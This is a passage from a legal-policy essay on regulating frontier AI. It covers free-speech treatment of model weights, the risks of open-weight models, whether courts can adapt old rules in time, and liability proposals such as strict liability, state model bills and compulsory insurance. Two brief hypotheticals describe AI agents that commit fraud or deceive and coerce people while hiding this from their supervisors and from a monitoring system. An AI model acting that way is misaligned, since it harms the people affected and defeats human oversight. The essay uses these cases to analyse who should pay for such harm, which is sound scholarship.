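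If weights are like a machine, the government can regulate what they do. A court can also treat a file as both speech and machine. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it. Courts could well treat weights the same way. The judge in *Garcia* similarly distinguished the design of a chatbot app from the ideas its characters expressed.

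Under this approach, the result may depend on the kind of danger. An AI agent that breaks into a network performs an act, so restricting that ability looks like regulating a machine. A model that explains how to grow a virus gives information, and a law against such explanations restricts them because of their content. The free-speech objection is therefore weaker for hacking, where the evidence that AI creates new capable actors is also stronger. A developer can sometimes reduce one ability and still publish the model, as Moonshot AI did, which makes a narrow restriction easier to defend than a ban on open weights.

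Treating AI as a service suits closed models, because the government can require the provider to check its customers and refuse some requests without forbidding publication. Export controls fit services poorly, as the June order showed, but Congress could fix that by amending the statute. Rules for services would still not cover people who run downloaded weights at home.

Courts have not chosen among these descriptions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes that any licensing system for weights include speech protections in case the First Amendment turns out to apply. In film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and justify any refusal, and it required prompt court review. The June letter would have failed that standard, since Anthropic says it gave no specific details of the government's concern. Thorlin (2026),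 in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

### What openness gives and what nobody can take back

Open-weight models let researchers examine and alter a system they could otherwise only query from outside, and they help new companies compete. Just Security points out that most universities, start-ups and governments will never be able to build a frontier model, and that many cannot afford to depend on expensive closed ones. Open models also have defensive uses. A hospital can run one on its own machines to look for security flaws without sending patient records to another company, and no foreign government can switch the model off. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should preserve a mix of open and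 closed models so that defensive tools spread widely.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) accepts that openness makes new research possible, but warns that nobody can recall a model after its release. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model can publish a better version, but attackers will keep the old one.

The strength of this objection depends on what else people can already download. If an equally capable model is available, one more release adds little danger, and an American ban would mainly push users towards Chinese models. The objection is much stronger for the first open-weight model with a dangerous new ability, because its release ends the months in which only a few companies could supply that ability. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* therefore opposes a ban on open models but would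 not exempt their developers from duties to reduce risk.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right *chokepoints*, which are steps in making or supplying AI that only a few parties control, such as the manufacture of advanced chips. Export controls at such a step can delay a foreign developer that has not yet trained its model.

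## Whether courts can adapt old rules in time

The Commerce Department struggled to treat the use of a hosted model as an export because officials had written the export rules for things that cross borders. Governments can respond to this kind of misfit by writing a better rule, or they can write fewer special rules and leave new technology to the general law of negligence, fraud, property and crime, which judges can apply to machines that nobody foresaw.

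In the 2026 article *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson defends the second course. Dickinson thinks the future needs protection from hasty law, and that the legislators who often talk of "future-proofing" the law against AI have it backwards.

### A history of overreaction

The Catholic Church at first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art". After reformers used it to spread Luther's criticisms across Europe, the Church required approval before publication and drew up an index of forbidden books. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion". In the 1950s a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, the Senate held hearings, and the publishers censored themselves because they feared Congress would otherwise censor them.

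Dickinson's most useful example is the elevator, because elevators could kill people. In 1857 a New York department store installed the first one for passengers, then removed it because customers refused to ride in it. When accidents led to lawsuits, courts asked whether the people responsible had taken reasonable care, as they would have in a case about a staircase or a haystack. Legislatures passed more specific rules. Many states banned anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. New York barred women from working as operators before seven in the morning. Minnesota required operators to be licensed, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

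Dickinson mocks these laws, but elevator statutes of the period also required safety clutches and automatic doors, which look like good ideas. A history of overreactions cannot show how often legislators were right to worry, because it leaves out the cases in which they were right.

The argument about AI itself is stronger. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson, following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that defamation law can cover such a statement even though no human wrote it, because the law requires only that someone publish a false and damaging statement and be at fault in doing so. In 1983 a Georgia court dealt with a telephone directory that had changed a garage's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear", without needing to decide who had composed the new version. By the same reasoning, an AI developer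 is liable if bad design caused the false statement, or if it learns of the statement and keeps publishing it when it could stop.

Dickinson admits that accidents are harder. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the victim may be unable to show whether to blame a programmer, the training data or some interaction of the car's parts. But judges have dealt with unexplained accidents before, and can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself (*res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself"). Courts could also impose strict liability, or adopt Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the average for all humans and machines doing the same task. They could even leave the law alone and let people insure themselves. Dickinson doesn't choose among these options, but points out that they already exist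 and that lawyers know their drawbacks.

### Why special statutes go wrong

Legislators who write rules for one technology need to know a lot about it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people, many of whom don't know what they would prefer until they have to choose. Dickinson notes that after a century of interest, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for people. Nobody is likely to know more about the harms and benefits of a new chatbot.

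Legislators ask the industry for advice, and the industry has its own interests. California rushed through a consumer privacy law in 2018 to head off a ballot measure, and lobbyists supplied some of the language that softened it. Large companies could also afford to comply more easily than small ones. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, gives a reason to expect courts to be less biased toward industry. Before anyone has been defamed online, few people care enough about the issue to lobby, but internet providers already know they will be sued. In court, the victim and the provider both have a lawyer and a strong interest in winning.

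A statute can also remain in force after the conditions it was written for have changed. Congress passed the main federal computer-intrusion law in the 1980s, when few people used computers. The government later used it to prosecute a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons in a database he was allowed to use for work. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected the government's reading of the law in *Van Buren v. United States*, partly because that reading would have made it a crime to lie on a dating site in breach of the site's terms.

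Dickinson presents *Van Buren* as a warning about statutes, but the case also shows how slowly courts can settle a statute's meaning. Lower courts had disagreed about this one for decades before the Supreme Court first interpreted it.

### The law of the horse

This line of argument goes back at least to 1996, when Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject was hardly a field of its own. He compared it to "the law of the horse". Many cases concern people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a student who read only those cases would learn contract and tort law badly. Easterbrook thought it better to study the general rules and then apply them to horses or computers.

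Lawrence Lessig, whose work on the different things that restrain people was Surden's starting point, replied in 1999 with an example about pornography. A shopkeeper who must not sell it to children can usually see that a customer is a child, and few children could disguise their age. Website operators at that time could not see their visitors. The same rule could apply to both sellers but protect children far less well online, because it relied on sellers being able to see their customers, which no legislator had needed to mention.

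In his reply, Lessig identifies what is missing from the case for general law. Dickinson writes that it matters "not in the least" whether a robber uses a sword or a 3D-printed gun, since the wrong is the same. That is true of a robber on trial, but the argument leaves out people who could not have bought a gun from a dealer and can now print one.

Easterbrook could still be right about most of the law. Crootof and Ard, who see a need for new rules much more readily than Dickinson does, also say that most existing law applies to most new technology without difficulty. The disagreement is about whether judges can also repair the minority of rules that relied on a practical barrier.

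### How judges restore a balance

American search law is the best evidence that courts can adapt old rules in time. The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", and courts have built hundreds of detailed rules on that phrase. Many of these rules look arbitrary. For example, police need a warrant to search a house but generally don't need one to search a car for the same evidence.

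Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argues that the amendment's rules make sense as a series of corrections. The Supreme Court tends to tighten the limits on police when a new tool makes evidence much easier for them to get, and tends to loosen those limits when a new tool helps criminals hide evidence. It loosened them for cars, for example, because a suspect could drive the evidence away while an officer was still seeking a warrant. Kerr compares the judges to drivers who adjust the accelerator to hold a steady speed over hills.

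*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) had the opposite result. Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under hot lamps at home in Oregon. From the street, they pointed a thermal imager at the building and saw that part of it was unusually warm. They had not entered or touched the house, so under the older view of a search they did not need a warrant. The Supreme Court held that they had searched it, because the device revealed details of the home that they could once have learned only by going inside.

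In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed its movements for four weeks. Although officers had always been free to follow a car on public roads, all nine justices ruled against the government. Five did so because the police had physically attached something to the car. The other four, in an opinion by Justice Samuel Alito, did so because the tracker had made long-term surveillance easy. Before computers, Alito wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because watching someone for weeks took so many officers that the police rarely did it. Surden makes the same argument in almost the same words.

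The Court has continued in this direction. In 2018, it held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location data from a phone company. In June 2026, it held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining a few hours of location data is also a search, as the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes Kerr as saying that equilibrium-adjustment is now the Court's "adopted methodology".

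Slobogin (2012), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that Kerr's theory does not easily explain many of the Court's cases. For example, police may photograph a fenced garden from an aircraft without a warrant, although flight gave them a view they had lacked. Kerr treats the aircraft as a way to defeat the fence, which was also a device for hiding things. That is a possible answer, but a theory that lets its user choose the starting point so freely can explain almost any case. The location cases are better evidence because the justices in those cases discussed what had become easier.

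The protection in *Kyllo* could weaken as more people acquire thermal cameras, and rulings that use this method elsewhere could have the same weakness. The Court limited its ruling to devices that are "not in general public use". If thermal cameras became as common as binoculars, the police might no longer need a warrant to point one at a house.

### Whether private law has anything similar

Kerr's theory concerns only the relationship between the police and the people they investigate. Judges have supervised that relationship for two centuries, and the Constitution requires them to keep it reasonable. They also have a constant supply of cases, because defendants who face prison have a strong reason to challenge the searches that produced the evidence, and the state pays for a lawyer if they are poor.

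When more people can do harm, the relations among millions of strangers change. No legal text tells a court to keep those relations as they were, and nobody can sue over the general increase in danger. The closest private law comes to addressing it is the Hand formula, which requires a developer to take more care as the number of potential attackers grows. But the formula applies to one defendant at a time, and only if the claimant can produce the numbers it needs.

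American railways show what can happen when courts keep a rule after technology has undermined the reasoning behind it. In 1842 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that a railway worker injured by a colleague's mistake could not recover damages from the employer, because workers accepted the risks of the job. The court partly reasoned that workers were well placed to look after their own safety. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) describes how power brakes and automatic couplers undermined this reasoning. Once such equipment existed, the companies that bought the freight cars could prevent many deaths that the workers could not. But they had little reason to pay for it while the courts kept the old rule. Of the 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress required the equipment and stopped companies that lacked it from arguing that their workers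 had accepted the risk.

The elevator cases pose a similar problem for Dickinson, who mentions one of them in a footnote. In *Ziemann v. Kieckhefer Elevator* (1895), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of an injured person's claim against the manufacturer because the two had no contract. It also refused to treat elevators as especially dangerous, partly because they were so widely used. Courts later abandoned the contract requirement, as in the case of the snail in the ginger beer, and by the 1960s they were holding manufacturers strictly liable for some defects without legislation requiring it. Courts did adapt general law to mass-produced goods, but it took them about two generations, and they had many injuries to learn from.

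Judges sometimes adapt a rule before the case that would expose its flaw reaches court. An old maxim gave a landowner everything above the land, up to the heavens. In 1815 an English court declined to call a board overhanging a garden a trespass, reasoning that otherwise a balloonist would owe damages to the owner of every field below. The judge could foresee this absurd result because it followed from the rule itself. But a rule that has worked because skilled criminals were scarce produces no absurd result in the case at hand, so nothing alerts the judge to the problem.

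Kerr's theory suggests that if AI makes criminals harder to find, courts could loosen the limits on the police, as they did for cars, perhaps by giving investigators easier access to records of what people ask AI models. That would help the police identify attackers who use closed models, but it would also expose everyone else's conversations and would not require developers to prevent attacks.

### What it means for law to keep up

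Bennett Moses complains that people accuse the law of failing to "keep up" without saying what keeping up would involve, and points out that most inventions don't require the law to change. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or the latest device. In the 2007 article, Bennett Moses sorts the real problems into four kinds. A new activity may need its own law. It may be unclear whether an old rule applies. A rule may cover too much or too little. Or a rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true, or that no longer justifies the cost of enforcing the rule.

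Courts are good at settling unclear rules. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex came into force. A telex was written, like a letter, but instantaneous, like a telephone call, and letters and calls had different rules. The court chose the telephone rule. Judges can also stretch a judge-made rule to fit its purpose more freely than they can a statute. If a statute makes the driver of a horse-drawn carriage pay for injuring pedestrians, it probably doesn't cover motor cars. If the same rule came from earlier cases, a judge could extend it to them.

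Frontier AI mostly raises the problem of the false premise, which courts are less able to fix. The laws against hacking and biological weapons are already clear, and a judge cannot make them deter more people by interpreting them differently.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the wider difficulty the *pacing problem*. Technology is speeding up while the institutions that make law are standing still or slowing down. He counts courts among the slow institutions. Dickinson uses the pacing problem to argue against statutes and regulations, since a rule that takes years to write may describe a technology that people have stopped using. This is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but it does not show that a court will be any faster. Bennett Moses observes that litigation and legislation are both slow.

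David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows which harms to guard against. By the time the harms are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Courts face this later stage because they act after somebody has been hurt. They know more about the harms than a legislature did at the start, but have fewer ways to act on that knowledge.

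Kerr argues that the Supreme Court should generally decline cases about a new technology until the technology and its uses have settled, because a judge who acts early may restore the wrong balance. This was sound advice for telephones and cars, but for AI it may mean waiting indefinitely, since the models in use when a case begins are usually obsolete by the time it ends.

### How long a ruling takes

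A court cannot rule until someone is injured, finds a defendant and sues. The ruling then binds only the parties unless an appeal court adopts it. The search cases show how long this can take even when defendants have lawyers and strong motives.

| Case | Tool | When the police used it | When the Supreme Court ruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kyllo* | Thermal imager | 1992 | 2001 |
| *Jones* | GPS tracker | 2005 | 2012 |
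| *Carpenter* | Phone company's location records | 2011 | 2018 |
| *Chatrie* | Location records of all phones near a crime | 2019 | 2026 |

*Chatrie* began when a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in May 2019, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The police asked Google which phones had been nearby. Seven years later the Supreme Court decided that this was a search and sent the case back to the appeals court, which must still decide whether the warrant was reasonable. Before the ruling, Google had announced that it would move this kind of data onto users' own phones, and its engineers had changed the practice.

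Few disputes reach the Supreme Court, so these cases overstate the usual delay. In federal judiciary statistics from the past decade, the median time from filing a civil suit to trial has been roughly two to three years, and an appeal commonly takes most of another year. These figures exclude the time between the injury and the filing, which may be long. Most suits end sooner, but usually because the parties settle or a judge dismisses the claim. A settlement compensates the victim but sets no precedent. *Garcia* is typical in that it ended in a settlement, though the judge had ruled quickly, about seven months after the boy's mother sued.

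Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to seven months in tests of hacking ability. Before a suit over the first harmful use of a closed model reached trial, anyone could probably download an equally capable model. If the court then ordered the developer to add a safeguard, the order would affect only the closed model, because nobody would control the downloaded copies of the open one.

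The comparison is a little unfair to the courts, because companies respond to judgments they expect as well as those already made. A developer's lawyers know that a ruling in 2029 will apply to what the company does in 2026, so if they expect to lose, they have a reason to advise more care now. Bennett Moses similarly argues that early in a technology's development, before regulators have written standards, tort law may be the only legal pressure on engineers to think about safety. A precedent about an older model can also remain useful. For example, a decision that developers must test for dangerous abilities before release would apply to each later model without a new lawsuit.

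The prospect of a court ruling influences a company only if the company can roughly predict the ruling and expects to have to pay. Both conditions are doubtful at present, because much of the law on AI developers is unsettled and the worst harms would cost more than any developer owns. A slow court therefore has the most influence over a large company that fears a familiar kind of claim.

### Harms that courts can learn from

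Case-by-case law improves when similar cases recur. If chatbots defame a thousand people a year, some victims will sue, different judges will try different rules, and appeal courts can choose among them. Mistakes matter less because a later court can correct them and money can make up for most of the loss. Bennett Moses argues that a question that arises often enough to do widespread damage will reach a court about as quickly as it could get through a legislature. Defamation and faulty self-driving cars and medical software all raise questions of this kind. For these, Dickinson's advice seems right, and a special statute could easily make things worse.

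Bennett Moses lists conditions that weaken tort law, and several of them apply to AI even when the harm is common. Tort law works less well when the harm is spread so thinly that nobody finds it worth suing, when causation is hard to prove, or when the right precaution involves many competing considerations. For example, a court that hears about one attack will look at the safeguard that would have stopped it, but it may never hear from the hospitals that use the same ability to find their own security flaws. Public enforcement or a regulator can help with such harms, and people can still recover from mistakes in dealing with them.

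Courts have no cases from which to develop rules for a rare disaster until it happens. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year will take a century, on average, to produce its first claimant. If it is an epidemic that kills millions, the first case will also come too late to be useful. No defendant could pay, many of the people entitled to compensation would be dead, and no rule the judges developed could make up for the harm. An irreversible release of a dangerous model poses the same problem on a smaller scale, since a court can order a company to stop distributing the weights but can't retrieve the copies. Bennett Moses generally wants legislatures to wait for the courts, but makes an exception where the risk is severe or irreversible. Judges do not ban a technology of their own accord, so the legislature has to make that decision.

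The English Crown reached a similar conclusion about printing. In Dickinson's account, it began to license publications because punishing authors afterwards no longer worked. By the time officials had found the printer of a seditious pamphlet, countless copies were in circulation. The Crown feared criticism, and the world is better off because it failed to suppress it. The history of the press shows that governments will misuse a power to approve things in advance. But the Crown was right that punishment afterwards can't control what people are able to copy, and this applies equally to files that could do real damage.

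Dickinson would probably answer that people have predicted catastrophe from one invention after another, and that legislators cannot reliably tell which prediction will come true. A law against an imagined disaster does harm from the day it takes effect, partly by discouraging people from building useful tools. The largest AI companies would help to write it, and it would still be in force long after the models it described were out of use. Any legislature that acts in advance has to take these objections seriously.

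They are weaker as a reason to wait for the first injury. Not knowing what a technology will do is a good reason to wait when mistakes are easy to correct, because people can use what they learn in the meantime. When a mistake is permanent, that information comes too late to change the decision. Dickinson accepts legal change that is rare, modest and general, and a rule confined to irreversible harms might qualify.

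## Proposals to change who pays for harm

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law will do more for AI safety than new rules would. Legal experts are less sure. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents show who must pay when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful a developer has to be. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns of cases in which an agent does something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

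Most proposed reforms try to fix one of two weaknesses in negligence law. Victims must show what the company should have done differently, and a company has little financial reason to prevent a harm that would cost more than it owns.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts already impose strict liability for harm caused by a few very dangerous activities. The rule goes back to an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. The usual modern example is blasting. If a construction firm's dynamite throws a rock through someone's roof, the firm pays for the roof however carefully it placed the charge.

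The Restatement (Third) of Torts classifies an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

The first part limits strict liability to dangers that care cannot remove. For such dangers, a negligence rule leaves the loss with the victim and gives nobody a reason to ask whether the activity is worth the risk. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was necessary or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask similarly narrow questions about AI, such as whether a company used well-established safety methods, but not whether it should have built so capable a system before anyone knew how to control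 it. Strict liability would make the company pay even if it had been careful, so the company would have to consider that question itself.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI meets this part of the test by its developers' own account. ("Ultrahazardous" is an older term for "abnormally dangerous".) Developers report that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that no safeguard is perfect, so some danger remains whatever they do.

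As Porcaro admits, courts applying this doctrine have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, which leaves out much of the harm from hacking. The test also assumes that everyone takes reasonable care. Read literally, that includes the attacker, and someone who uses a model to destroy a hospital's records is not taking reasonable care. In *Perkins v. F.I.E.* (1985), a federal appeals court refused to treat the sale of handguns as ultrahazardous, partly because the injuries came from what other people did with the guns. The doctrine therefore suits an agent that breaks into a company on its own better than a model that follows a criminal's instructions.

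### Why more users mean a weaker claim

Driving is dangerous even when everybody drives carefully, but drivers are not strictly liable for accidents because nearly everyone drives. The usual justification is that drivers expose each other to roughly the same danger and share the benefits. Strict liability would mostly move money among the same people.

This exception makes it harder for people harmed by AI to win strict liability claims as dangerous models spread. If a thousand laboratories ran models that could break into networks, a court might well compare them to firms that use dynamite. If ten million people ran the same models at home, everyone else would be in far more danger, but running one would look more like driving a car. Negligence law, by contrast, requires more care under the Hand formula as the number of potential attackers grows. A rise in the number of capable actors can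 therefore strengthen a negligence claim against a developer while weakening a strict liability claim.

A victim's lawyer could reply that the dangerous activity is training and releasing a frontier model, which only a few companies do. But the Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as a common activity even where a single company does it, because the wires reach most homes. A developer with hundreds of millions of weekly users could argue that its model is common in the same way. The lawyer might do better with a narrower description, such as running an agent that was trained to hack and has no safeguards. As with the wagon and the car, much depends on how the parties describe the activity.

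The victim has a better argument based on why common activities are exempt. A hospital that uses a chatbot to write letters does not expose attackers or developers to anything like the danger they create for the hospital. A judge who considered the reason for the exemption could decide that it should not apply here, but one who only asked how many people use AI would probably rule for the developer. Porcaro does not discuss this part of the test.

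### Whether hosts, users or developers should pay

Porcaro would make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it *jointly and severally* liable for harm from testing or using it. The victim could collect the full amount from either, and the two would then settle their shares between themselves. This helps when the user can't pay, because a large cloud company usually can. It would also give hosts a reason to watch what their customers do. But a florist whose agent unexpectedly harmed a stranger could owe the whole sum despite having no way to test or repair the model.

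The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would instead make only frontier developers strictly liable and would exempt independent hosts, deployers and users. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The bill classifies the development, training and release of frontier models as abnormally dangerous, so a judge would not have to apply the two-part test. One of its findings is that a "small number" of companies do this work, which would make the activity uncommon no matter how many people used the models.

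The bill covers only catastrophes, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the bill, developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers, or defend themselves by saying that the model acted autonomously. The institute's plain-language summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims cannot prove negligence when they cannot get the evidence about a model's design and training, which only a few laboratories hold.

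The bill would extend liability to every frontier developer in the model's "chain of development", including the developer of any model from which the harmful one was distilled, and each could have to pay the full amount. If a Chinese company copied an American model's answers without permission to train its own model, and that model caused a disaster, the American company could therefore face a claim. It could defend itself by arguing that its contribution was too remote. It could also seek a share of the money from the Chinese company, but it probably wouldn't get it. But a small firm that stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model would owe nothing under the bill, because it had never trained a model large enough to count as a frontier developer, though it could still be liable for negligence.

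The bill also does little about developers who cannot pay. It applies only to the largest harms, which are most likely to bankrupt a company, and it does not require anyone to buy insurance.

Members of Congress have proposed other divisions of the cost. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The earlier AI LEAD Act would allow claims against both developers and deployers. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. Victims could still pursue the deployer if the developer was bankrupt or out of reach.

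### When the agent does wrong and its user is innocent

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for three legal changes to make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In earlier work, Weil explains how new rules could do both.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to address the conduct of AI systems. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities. It hides what it is doing, so even a careful user would not notice. Under current law, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the fraud, and there may have been no such precaution.

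Under SB 358, the victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If they proved both, the developer would pay. Because some torts depend on a state of mind, a court would presume that the agent had the same state of mind the court would infer from similar conduct by a human. The developer could try to rebut that presumption.

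The bill would close the gap that Weil describes by making developers responsible for unintended harm caused by their agents. It would not help the hospital, because the man who attacked it intended the harm. Victims of deliberate misuse would still have to rely on negligence law.

### Making companies pay for near misses

A court cannot collect full damages for a catastrophe that costs more than the company responsible owns. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) suggests charging the company earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would pay *punitive damages* on top of compensation for the smaller harm.

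In Weil's example, an AI system has to recruit people for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and hides this from its human supervisors and from an AI system monitoring it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that using such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, and the court would split this among the participants, awarding each another $20 million.

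Punitive damages for near misses could have a large effect on incentives. For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.2 per cent chance of bankruptcy is an expected loss of only $20 million. If the company expected to pay punitive damages after a near miss, it would face a bill of $2 billion, a hundred times as much, which it could afford.

This calculation assumes that a near miss and a successful lawsuit will follow whenever a company takes such a risk. If they followed only one time in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect, and the company would again be unable to pay. Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if catastrophes come without warning. It could also work badly if companies found cheap ways to prevent small accidents but not large ones.

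American law poses several obstacles to Weil's proposal. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims of AI could seldom prove. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of an imagined catastrophe would be outside it. However, in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but states cannot change the constitutional limits.

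The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it chose 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2, the award would fall to $200 million, and at 2 per cent it would be $20 billion. Weil replies that every attempt to reduce AI risk depends on some such estimate, even if unstated, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but a regulator's rough estimate leads to a rule that the company can read in advance, rather than an award it could not have predicted.

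### Compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could require a developer to prove that it can pay for harm before it releases a dangerous model. Most American states already require drivers to do this by buying insurance. Weil proposes that the required coverage should rise with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that could not get insurance, or raise enough money from investors to cover itself, could not release the model.

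Insurance makes a company pay for a risk before any harm occurs. The judgment-proof company that would not spend $300 million on a precaution would have to pay at least $1 billion to insure the same risk in full. Taking the precaution would therefore save it money, if the insurer could verify that the precaution worked. Weil also expects an insurer to be more cautious than a developer that is confident in its own system.

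Mandatory insurance depends on insurers being able to price the risk. Car insurers can use records of millions of accidents, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Losses may also come all at once, because a flaw in one popular model could affect thousands of policyholders. No insurer could cover a trillion-dollar claim, which would use up roughly the whole capital of the American property and casualty insurance industry. The law would therefore have to limit the required cover, and the AI company would again have little to lose from harm above that limit. Some states, including California and New York, also bar companies from insuring against punitive damages, which makes it harder to combine the two.

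One model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited nuclear companies' liability and required them to buy insurance up to the limit. The public bears much of the risk above it. Weil opposes copying this for AI. Regulators can require nuclear plants to be safe because engineers know how to make them safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, and a limit on liability would remove the developer's reason to find out. This objection is persuasive if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. If the aim is to compensate victims, a limited sum that is certain to be available may be worth more than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company.

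### Objections to making developers pay more

Ryan Calo predicts that courts will hesitate to impose strict liability on a useful technology. That is a problem for Porcaro, who expects someone to argue for strict liability in court, but it matters less for Weil, who wants legislatures to act. Weil reasons that companies respond to the liability they expect, and a statute can shape those expectations before any case is decided.

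Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability because negligence takes more account of benefits to other people. Suppose releasing a model would bring society $5 billion in benefits and $2 billion in expected harm, for a net gain of $3 billion, and the developer would earn $1 billion of the benefits. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for all of the harm, so it would expect to lose $1 billion and would not release the model. Under negligence, it would not be liable if it took reasonable care, so it could release the model. Weil answers that governments should reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers leave other people to bear the harm. This works if governments can identify the benefits. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because a developer that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from it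 but, under strict liability, would have to pay for everyone's misuse.

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that states should not make these rules because social norms about AI are still forming, state governments and judges lack the necessary expertise, and companies, especially small ones, would struggle with dozens of different laws. In 2025 Frazier supported a proposal in Congress to block many state AI laws for ten years. The Senate later rejected it 99 to 1.

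Weil, by contrast, argues that uncertainty about AI's dangers favors liability. A regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous AI is, but a liability rule costs a company little if its product turns out to be safe. Weil also argues that strict liability cannot create a confusing patchwork of state laws, because it contains no instructions to comply with. In every state, a company has the same incentive to avoid causing harm.

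This argument is only partly convincing. A company would not need a different model for each state, but it would still have to plan for the damages it could owe in the harshest one. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply to any model that someone in the state could use, even if the harm happened elsewhere. If one large state passed it, that state could determine how much companies would owe for a disaster anywhere in the country, subject to constitutional limits on how far state law can reach.

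The policy analyst Dean Ball, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, worries about innovation more generally. Ball observes that many successful American technologies, including space launches, mobile phone towers and social media, developed with some protection from lawsuits. Software makers have had an informal version of this protection, partly because courts struggle to define careful programming. Ball doubts this protection will last for AI and is not certain that it should.

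Ball suggests letting AI systems negotiate a contract for each business use. A florist would get more generous terms than a hospital, and AI companies that took part would be protected from tort claims. A reader of the essay replied that the central dispute is about injured strangers, who have no contract with the developer. Ball's contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but the bystanders would have no say in the amount. The proposal also leaves out attackers, since someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital will not negotiate a contract.

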